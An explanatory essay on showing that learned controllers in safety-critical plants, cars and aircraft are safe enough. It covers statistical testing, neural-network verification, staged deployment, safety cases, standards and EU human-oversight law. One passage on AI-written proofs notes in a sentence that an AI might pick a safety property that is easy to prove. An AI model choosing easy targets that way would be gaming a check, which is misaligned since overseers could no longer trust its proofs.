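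Suppose engineers are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than that, perhaps because a simple, well-tested safety system backs up the learned software. Their odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1, so they must roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. If they start with 10% confidence, the odds must rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

This is a valid reply to the 1993 papers, but the 90% is then difficult to justify. A good record on earlier projects supports it less than it seems to. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an engineering method that has succeeded ten times out of ten, with nothing else known about it, has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding next time. The advantage of Zhao and colleagues' method can also vanish once failures have occurred. In an example with 43 deaths, their method needs 79 billion miles and the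 conventional one needs about 5 billion.

Updates also weaken the evidence. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death and its maker then changes the software. If engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, Zhao and colleagues require another 19 million miles. If they are 80% sure, they need 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. A company that retrains its controller every few months could always be short of the required miles.

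A better approach is to require less reliability from the complicated part of the system. Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting safety functions in separate, simple systems, which are easier to analyse and may not need extreme claims of reliability. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have another safeguard. At the terminal, the trip is that safeguard. If it fails one time in 100, and its failures are independent of the learned controller's, the controller can fail 100 times as often as is acceptable for the tank as a whole.

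### Driverless fleets and partly automated cars

A large fleet gathers hours quickly, and the results for driverless cars are now very good. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Compared with an estimate for average human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers. A count that small could be low by chance, but even if the expected number were nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

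The benefit has held up as the fleet has grown. After about 170 million miles, Waymo reported reductions of 82% in injuries and 92% in serious injuries. Much of the reduction came at intersections, where there were 15 injury crashes between vehicles, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%.

These are the company's own comparisons, but outside researchers reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reports in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that they had 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. The rate of all police-reportable crashes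 was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The institute's check is only partly independent, because it relies on mileage that Waymo chooses to publish. Other companies don't have to disclose theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. The cars in the study also stayed off freeways and often drove without passengers who could be injured (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

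Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo has driven too few miles to report fatal crashes separately. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in the 3/r calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths and unchanged software. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit vehicles stopped at a light.

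Partly automated cars, which still need a supervising driver, have no comparable record. IIHS (2024) found little evidence in crash and insurance data that partial automation prevents collisions. The clearest results came from BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for years. IIHS president David Harkey described partial automation as a convenience feature, like power windows or heated seats.

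The evidence on inattention suggests that the supervising driver is part of the problem, but driverless taxis also differ from partially automated cars in many other ways. They have far more sensors, professional maintenance crews and limited service areas. In ordinary cars, automatic emergency braking already prevents many of the crashes that partial automation might otherwise prevent. The crash data still justify treating the two separately, so a carmaker can't cite Waymo's record in support of a system that needs a driver.

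### Proving things about a neural network

A proof can cover every input in a range, which no number of tests can do. The standard example for proofs about neural networks is ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers stored the instructions in a table of about two gigabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft's computer. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to reproduce an early version of the table in a few megabytes.

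Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the angle between their headings, and the two speeds. It scores five instructions, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the instruction with the lowest score.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property applied at distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the other aircraft within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and both aircraft flying faster than 560 knots.

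A network has 300 internal units. Each adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. If an engineer knew which units were passing on zero, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, and a standard algorithm could find any input that broke the rule. But there are 2^300 combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by delaying the decision about whether each unit passes on zero for as long as possible and ruling out large groups of combinations at once. It proved the head-on property for 42 networks in about eight hours of computing. For another property, it found an input for which one network gave the wrong instruction.

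The proof of the head-on result is valid but shows very little, because two aircraft closing at those speeds from 1,800 feet meet in less than a second, too soon for any turn to separate them. The property also covers only a single instruction, whereas avoiding a collision takes a series of them. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that obeyed instantly and an intruder that flew straight, and still found cases that ended in a collision.

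Verifiers can handle much larger networks than they could in 2017. One called α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the annual competition for such tools, can verify some image networks with millions of parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network, though usually only for narrow properties, such as that tiny changes to a picture don't change its label. Size is therefore no longer the main obstacle to verifying a controller with a few measurements and one valve. A terminal could plausibly prove that its learned policy never opens the inlet valve further when the level is above 9.8 metres. A language model that advises operators is harder to verify because nobody can write down precisely what counts as good advice.

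### Proofs written by AI

In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of major mathematical results, and a computer checked every step. The same ability could greatly reduce the work needed for proofs about control software, which has been a serious obstacle. Gerwin Klein and colleagues spent about 20 person-years on their proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel, published in 2009, which covered 8,700 lines of code.

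Proofs that are quick and easy to produce would help most after a controller is changed. An engineer could retrain the controller and have the AI prove the same safety property again overnight, without waiting years for new test data. Reviewers would have to read the property and its assumptions, but not the proof, which the checking program verifies. Someone other than the AI should write the property and assumptions, because the AI may choose a property that is easy to prove.

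In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proof. The first was that proofs contain mistakes, a problem that machine checking largely solves. The second, which AI does not address, was that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description.

The smaller tank at the terminal has a limit of 10 metres, and its monitor starts closing the valve at 9.79. An AI might prove that the level can never pass the limit if the valve closes in five minutes. If the valve later corrodes and takes eight minutes to close, up to 24 cubic metres can flow in during that time instead of 15, and the level can reach 10.09 metres. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to this tank because it assumes the valve closes in five minutes.

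A proof is still valuable because it shows engineers what to test. A technician can time the valve every month, which is far easier than testing the whole system for thousands of years. But if there is one chance in 1,000 that the valve is slower than assumed, nobody can use the proof to claim a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false in practice. Such a record will be worth keeping if AI makes these proofs common.

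### Introducing a controller in stages

According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), only large-scale use can settle how safe a self-driving car is, but the uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. The usual response is to start with small-scale use, as ENEOS did at Yokkaichi. The table sets out a similar sequence for the fuel terminal.

| Stage | What the controller does | Evidence needed before the next stage |
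|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Fills a simulated tank | Thousands of deliveries within limits, including some with stuck valves and frozen gauges |
| Running in the background | Reads live measurements, but its commands go only to a log | Sensible commands in all seasons and for all kinds of delivery; a simulator that predicts the real level |
| Advice only | Recommends an inflow | Operators reject bad advice, including some that trainers planted |
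| Bounded control | Sets the valve on one tank, within narrow limits | The monitor rarely intervenes, and operators take over successfully in drills |
| Wider control | Gets wider limits, then more tanks | Continued records, and a return to an earlier stage after a major change |

Each stage leaves some evidence missing. A controller running in the background doesn't act on the plant, so the results of its commands can't be observed. If it commands an inflow of 400 cubic metres an hour while the real controller admits 300, the level it would have produced soon differs from the actual level, and only the actual level can be measured. Salako and Muhammad describe the same difficulty with a monitor that makes a car brake. If nothing bad happens afterwards, analysts still have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. In the advice stage, operators may correct the controller's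 mistakes without reporting them, so the terminal should record every recommendation they change and why.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a way to calculate how long each stage should last. The calculation starts from the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. If engineers put this at 92% and want 95% confidence of avoiding an accident, each month of safe operation justifies about five more.

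If the terminal runs the controller on one tank for six months without an accident, that justifies 30 more tank-months of operation. If the terminal then installs it on all 20 tanks, those 30 tank-months last six weeks. If those six weeks also pass without an accident, the total is 36 tank-months, which justifies another 180, or nine months on all 20 tanks.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. At 50% instead of 92%, each month of trial justifies only about six days of operation, and the same six-month trial would cover all 20 tanks for less than two days. Engineers might defend 92% for a simple monitor and trip, but few could defend it for a neural network on its own. Bishop and colleagues don't expect much confidence that a self-driving car for ordinary roads is free of dangerous faults, and they use their simplest formula for such cars only in a short early trial.

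The method also assumes that the future will resemble the past. Six quiet months may pass without a flood, a power cut or a frozen gauge. A terminal should therefore decide when to move to the next stage partly by which conditions the controller has encountered, and create the missing ones in drills. Staged introduction limits how many people an undiscovered fault can hurt, but the people near the first tank are still at risk, and a good early record does not justify starting with weak evidence.

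### Testing the crew and the automation together

An automated controller and its operator can each do well in separate tests and still fail together. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about two programs written by different teams for the same job. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. The same is probably true of a controller and its operator.

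Suppose one delivery in 100 is difficult because of an unusual fault. The controller fails in one ordinary delivery in 10,000 and one difficult delivery in ten. The operator would miss one in 100 of the failures in ordinary deliveries and half of those in difficult ones. An analyst who multiplies the two average rates expects about 1.6 joint failures in 100,000 deliveries. The actual figure is about 50, nearly all in difficult deliveries. Only a test that includes both the operator and the controller can reveal how often they fail together.

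In such a trial, the automation itself has to fail. A broken valve does not test how operators handle failed automation if the software keeps giving good advice, as the dispute over the Halden experiment showed. Trainers could freeze the gauge reading, stop the controller without an alarm, or have the software recommend the wrong tank and give a plausible reason. They should also include long periods when everything works, because operators who expect a failure will look for one.

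That limits the number of trials, because each crew can be surprised for the first time only once. To claim with 95% confidence that crews miss fewer than one such failure in ten, experimenters need 29 crews in a row to catch the failure. Showing a miss rate below one in 100 would take about 300 crews. If only eight crews are tested and all of them catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31%. Most plants don't have 29 crews, so they would have to pool results with others that use the same equipment.

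Crews also solve the same problem in different ways, which makes results hard to compare. Watkins and colleagues explain that in the US nuclear regulator's simulator studies, a member of the research team played the senior operator to keep the scenario on course. This helps measure how one operator responds, but trials of whole crews have to let the real senior operator make mistakes. They should measure how long each crew takes to reach the right action and count the crews that never do.

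Some tests can continue after the system enters service. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then notifies the screener that it was a test. A terminal could show an operator a false gauge reading in the same way, but only while the trip is working and a second person is watching the true level. If each of eight operators had two of these tests a year, the terminal would have 29 results in less than two years. Operators would come to expect the tests, so the results would somewhat overstate their performance, but operators who expect the gauge to fail are more likely to check it.

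## Safety cases, standards and regulators

Test results, proofs and drills can show that a plant is safe only if somebody explains how they fit together and what they leave out. In many industries the company explains this in a safety case, a written argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Standards and laws set what the company has to show. For learned controllers, most of these are still advice, proposals or laws that don't apply yet. European law will require human oversight of some AI systems, but it doesn't clearly require anyone to measure whether the overseer can do the job.

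### Claims, arguments and evidence

After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, Britain began requiring a safety case for every offshore installation. Nuclear sites and military aircraft have them too.

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that the trip on the petrol tank fails less than once in 100 demands. The evidence might be a record of 300 successful tests in a row. The argument links this evidence to the claim with reasons why the tests are a good guide to how an ageing switch will respond to real demands. Smaller claims support the larger ones, and each of the smallest needs its own evidence.

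Suppose the terminal wants a learned controller to set the inlet valve, and claims that the tank will overflow no more than once in 10,000 years. In trials the controller has run for three tank-years without a dangerous failure, which supports a claim of about one failure a year. If the operator misses one alarm in ten and the trip fails one time in 100, the tank would overflow once in 1,000 years, ten times as often as claimed. The terminal could close this gap by extending the trials to 30 tank-years without a dangerous failure, or by adding a monitor that stops nine in ten of the controller's failures and doesn't share the controller's gauge.

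The operator's one in ten is also a claim. It rests on four smaller ones, about time, information, skill and authority.

| Claim about the operator | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Time: the operator can stop the inflow before the tank overflows | The level takes an hour to rise from the alarm mark to the rim, and the slowest crew in drills needed 25 minutes | The terminal fits a larger inlet valve |
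| Information: the operator can find the true level when the controller's gauge is wrong | A second gauge with its own wiring and display | Both gauges stick for the same reason |
| Skill: the operator recognises that the controller has failed and knows what to do | Unannounced drills, some at night, in which the controller fails without a warning | New staff have never filled a tank by hand |
| Authority: the operator can stop a delivery without asking anyone | A written rule, and records showing that managers accepted needless stops | The pipeline company refuses to stop pumping |

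If any of these is false, the operator can't be relied on. For example, a valve that admits 1,000 cubic metres an hour instead of 400 would cut the hour to 24 minutes, less time than the slowest crew needed.

An operator's authority to act is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like an engineering matter. At the Buncefield depot, control-room staff had little control over the flow and timing of deliveries through two of the three pipelines. Authority can also weaken without any change to the rules. An operator whose manager complained about the last needless stop will probably wait for more evidence next time, which uses up the time available to act.

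### York's methods

The University of York has published two methods for building safety cases of this kind. AMLAS, from 2021, covers a single component trained on data. Its six stages are setting the scope, writing the safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it.

At the terminal, engineers would first work out what the controller must do to keep the tank safe and turn that into a measurable requirement, perhaps that it reduces the inflow within a minute of the level passing a certain mark. Then they would show that the training data included empty tanks, slow valves and frozen gauges, justify how they trained the model, and test it on cases the developers had not used. Finally, they would check that it still works when connected to the real gauge and valve. York wrote AMLAS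 mainly for models that learn from examples, so a policy trained by trial and error also needs an argument about its simulator and its reward.

SACE, published in 2022, covers a whole autonomous system in its surroundings. It includes hazards that arise when nothing has broken, and it requires an argument about what happens when the system leaves its operating envelope. Claims about the operator belong in this system-level safety case, because evidence about a neural network cannot show that the operator is awake and ready to take over.

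Both methods show clearly which questions an engineer has to answer, but they are less helpful in deciding how much evidence is enough. Two teams could follow AMLAS carefully and build controllers of very different reliability.

### Confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot air pipe. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years but had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and a further 30% unclassified.

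Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this problem is built into the method, because engineers who are asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and neglect evidence that it isn't. She proposed that they try to show that it is unsafe. In her own method of hazard analysis, engineers ask how each command could cause harm if it is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon. For example, the command to close the tank's inlet valve could stop too soon and leave the valve half open.

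Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that people can fill in a checklist just as complacently. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 addresses Leveson's point by having authors record and answer "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false, such as those in the last column of the tank's table.

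Defeaters are an improvement, but the people who write them may still choose the ones they can answer. It would help more if an outsider, whose job does not depend on the controller entering service, looked for them. There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents better than other kinds of regulation, because industries that adopted them usually changed many other things at the same time.

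### Why older standards fit learned software badly

Most standards for safety-critical software assume that an engineer wrote down what the program should do and then wrote code to do it. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, both rely on tracing, in which developers link each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. For the most critical aircraft software, they also trace the code back to show that it contains nothing unintended.

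This works well for the monitor on the terminal's smaller tank, where an inspector can find the line or two of code that implements the requirement to start closing the valve at 9.79 metres. In a learned controller, the code only multiplies and adds. The controller's behaviour depends on thousands of numbers set during training, and nobody can identify which ones carry out a particular requirement.

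Measures of test coverage also fail for neural networks. For the most critical aircraft software, tests must exercise every decision in the code and every condition within each decision. But a safe neural network and a dangerous one can use identical code. In a simple network, that code contains almost no decisions, so a single test can run all of it without showing how the network responds to other inputs.

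The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at the upper three of its four safety integrity levels. This advice was sensible at the time, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what evidence would be good enough. The older standards still suit the trip, the monitor and the fallback, which is another reason to use those parts for safety-critical functions.

### What the newer documents require

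ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in January 2024. It sorts uses of AI by their connection with safety. The AI might carry out a safety function, help engineers develop one, affect how often a safety function has to act, or have no effect on safety functions. The tank's learned controller affects how often the trip has to act, so the terminal has to show that the trip won't have to act too often. The report also sorts AI technologies by whether existing methods can show that they are safe, and one of its classes covers technologies for which no adequate methods are known. The report contains only advice, and the committee went on to draft a specification with requirements, TS 22440.

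ISO published PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It adds to two existing standards, one on malfunctions and one on hazards that arise when everything works as designed. Carmakers that follow it have to build a safety argument for the AI, justify their data and keep checking the AI after the car is sold. A PAS is a provisional specification, which ISO reviews after three years and eventually has to replace or withdraw.

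In aviation, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has drafted a standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Developers define the operating envelope in detail, then show that the data cover it, that the trained model meets its requirements, and that the version on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they tested. These steps replace tracing requirements to lines of code. The first edition covers models that finish learning before they are installed.

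In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration makes the same distinction between "learned" AI, which is fixed, and "learning" AI, which changes in service. It plans to begin with learned AI and with uses where failure matters less. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI by whether it assists people, works in a team with them, or acts with a high degree of autonomy. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover human factors as well as the technology.

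Nuclear regulators have moved cautiously on AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for AI lists four levels of autonomy, from AI that only gives a person information to AI that runs without human intervention. In September 2024 the commission published a paper with the British and Canadian regulators on developing AI for nuclear use. The paper recommends considering an AI system's autonomy together with the harm its failure could cause, and building on existing engineering principles where possible.

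In December 2025 the US cyber agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from several other countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical plants. It advises companies to keep people in the decision loop, to provide fail-safe mechanisms and not to use language models to make safety decisions.

| Document | Date | Force |
|---|---|---|
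| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | January 2024 | Advice |
| FAA roadmap | July 2024 | Plan |
| Nuclear regulators' joint paper | September 2024 | Advice |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Voluntary, provisional specification |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Still a draft in 2025 | Voluntary unless an authority adopts it |
| EASA's specifications | Proposed November 2025 | Proposal |
| CISA and partners' guidance | December 2025 | Advice |
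| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Law |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Law |

### European law on human oversight

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit legal requirement for human control, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. Companies that supply systems the Act classifies as high-risk must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output and reject it. The overseer must also be able to stop the system in a safe state and "remain aware" of automation bias.

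The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the companies that use high-risk AI systems, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, these articles cover three of the four claims about the tank's operator, but not the claim that the operator has enough time to act. A regulator could reasonably say that overseeing a system "effectively" requires enough time, but a company working through the text item by item could easily never check for it.

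None of these rules apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, 16 months later than first planned, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, a year later than first planned.

Article 14 does not cover many of the machines with the longest history of automation. Only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to aircraft, trains and cars, and the rest must come through each industry's own law. The Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules. The 2026 regulation moved machinery into the same group, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation already requires that a machine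 whose behaviour evolves must not act beyond its defined task and space, and that people must be able to correct it at all times.

Annex III probably does not cover the petrol tank either. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the infrastructure it lists is critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The same learned controller could therefore be high-risk on a gas network but not on a petrol tank. The terminal's controller might still come under the Act as a safety component of some other regulated product, such as equipment for explosive atmospheres.

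The 2026 regulation also changed what counts as a safety component. It excludes AI systems used only for non-safety purposes such as performance or convenience, but includes those whose failure would endanger health or safety. A supplier might say that its gas controller only optimises the flow and that an independent trip would catch any failure. The supplier may be right, but its case then depends on the trip, so a regulator should ask for evidence that the trip works before accepting the case.

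### Whether a duty to oversee works

The requirement about automation bias is the hardest to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act places this requirement on the provider, while the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and tiredness. Providers may treat the requirement as a duty to include a warning in the manual. The experiments on automation bias suggest a warning would achieve very little, since students told to verify everything made about as many errors as the rest.

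A breach would also be difficult to prove. One bad decision doesn't show that an overseer was biased, so a court would probably need experts to review the working conditions and perhaps the time stamps on decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" nonetheless makes results the legal standard, and that providers have to check whether their measures work. This reading is sensible, but courts have not yet confirmed it.

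A related duty has weakened. Companies must still help their staff understand AI, but the European Union now states that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The terminal's smaller tank could easily pass a checklist, because the console has a stop button, the operator has attended a course, and the manual has a page on automation bias. But at full inflow, the operator would need 15 minutes to respond to a problem and would have less than seven.

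Oversight can make a plant less safe. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error in 20 of every 100,000 deliveries, and the operator catches half of them. The operator also overrides the controller needlessly in 100 deliveries, and five of those overrides create a danger. Dangerous deliveries fall from 20 to 15. If the operator catches only a fifth of the errors, the total rises to 21, which is worse than having no oversight, and a checklist can't distinguish this case from the first.

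*Keeping an Eye on AI* defines oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. It also warns of an illusion of control, when an organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm but not the means. A stop button creates this illusion if stopping is unsafe. An operator who switches off an electricity grid's controller must still keep the grid running, which takes either a fallback controller or the skill to run it by hand.

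Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators will require it everywhere because of the cost. A cheaper rule would be to require evidence in proportion to the credit a company claims for its operators. If the company can show that a terminal's tank is safe even when the operator does nothing, it doesn't need to test its operators much. If it assumes that operators catch nine failures in ten, it should have to show this with its own controller and on an ordinary night shift. Companies would then have a reason to improve the trip instead of overestimating their operators.

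### One pilot at the controls

In European aviation, the regulator has asked for this sort of evidence first. Large airliners fly with two pilots, and manufacturers have proposed letting one fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, for about two to two and a half hours at a time. EASA commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as present practice. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it would be.

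It can be hard to notice that the pilot flying has become ill. In a simulation study, colleagues took an average of 90 seconds. Cameras and heart monitors do not yet detect illness as well as a colleague does, particularly when a pilot is confused but still conscious. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a pilot in the cruise may make no inputs for a long time. More than half of such medical events can't be predicted from routine examinations.

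Waking the other pilot doesn't restore a full crew at once. According to earlier research, people think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. Air France 447 hit the sea less than five minutes after its autopilot disconnected. A procedure can require the woken pilot to stay out of decisions until fully alert, but most participants in the simulator found this hard to follow. Several called a fixed recovery time artificial, and it seemed especially unrealistic when the captain was the one who had been asleep.

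The lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In one simulated failure, a pilot made an error in choosing a diversion airport and corrected it only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) evaluated workload, situation awareness and decision-making in such flights. Toilet breaks are another difficulty, because healthy pilots go a little more than every two hours on average and the pilot flying would have to stay strapped in.

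These findings don't prove that flying the cruise with one pilot is dangerous. Manufacturers had not shared all the details of their planned systems, and one of the simulator experiments, which had few participants, found no effect of sleepiness on crew performance. Airlines already let one pilot nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes. But a company that wants to remove a safeguard should have to show that the replacement is as good, and no company has done this yet.

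EASA says it will now concentrate on introducing the new cockpit technology in flights that still have two pilots awake. This order is sensible because a system for detecting pilot illness can build up a track record while a second pilot is there to cover its failures. These flights cannot test how a pilot copes after two hours alone, so that will need separate trials.

### Control of retraining

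A safety case describes one version of a controller. If the terminal retrains the controller, the evidence in the safety case may no longer apply, even if the code is unchanged.

Under European law, a high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start doesn't have to comply with them until its design changes significantly. Once a supplier has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling identical ones. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Union adopted this approach to give suppliers enough time and to clarify the rules for systems already on the market, but it also gives suppliers a reason to leave an old controller alone or to describe retraining as a minor change. A supplier that finds a dangerous fault should not have to consider new paperwork when deciding whether to fix it.

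Agreeing on changes in advance is a better approach. The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers submit a plan describing the changes they intend to make to an AI model and how they will test them. If the agency approves the plan, they can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after sale.

At the terminal, such a plan might let engineers retrain the controller on recent deliveries, but not give it new measurements or wider limits. They would replay recorded situations and compare the new version's commands with the old one's. If the new version did no worse in any of 3,000 situations chosen at random, they could be 95% confident that it does worse in fewer than one in 1,000 situations of that kind. The records will contain few examples of rare faults, so the engineers would have to add test cases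 with stuck valves and frozen gauges themselves. They would also keep the old version ready to reinstall.

The claims about the operator also need rechecking. Suppose the old version always slowed the inflow well before the target, and operators came to take this as a sign that all was well. If the new version slows it later, they may stop good deliveries or learn to ignore late slowing, which used to warn them of a problem. Telling operators what has changed takes very little effort, and a few drills with the new version would show whether they had understood.

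### Monitoring and incident reports

Once the controller is in service, the terminal can compare the numbers in its safety case with what happens. Suppose the case for 20 tanks assumes that each controller causes a dangerously high level once every ten years on average, or two a year in total. If that assumption is right, the chance of six or more in the first year is about one in 60, so a terminal that has six should reopen the case without waiting for an overflow. Similarly, if the case assumes that operators respond within 25 minutes and two of them take 40, that assumption has failed, even though the trip closed the valve.

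Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The deployer must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's logs for at least six months, which seems short for a plant where a fault may take years to recur. Suspension works only if someone can still run the process without the system, and managers may be reluctant to order it if their operators haven't set a valve by hand for four years.

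The bigger weakness is that companies don't have to report near misses. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, so it would not count a night when the controller failed but an alert operator stopped the delivery, or one when the operator noticed nothing but the trip worked. Regulators need reports of both to find out whether oversight works. If companies reported only overflows, regulators would see only the cases in which every safeguard failed. The report by the Lion Air crew that survived the fault in MCAS omitted the details that would have most helped the next crew.

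Aviation has a partial remedy in confidential reporting. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and others, and people who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for plants with learned controllers would let operators at one terminal learn that a gauge at another had stuck, that the controller had kept a valve open, and how long it took somebody to notice.
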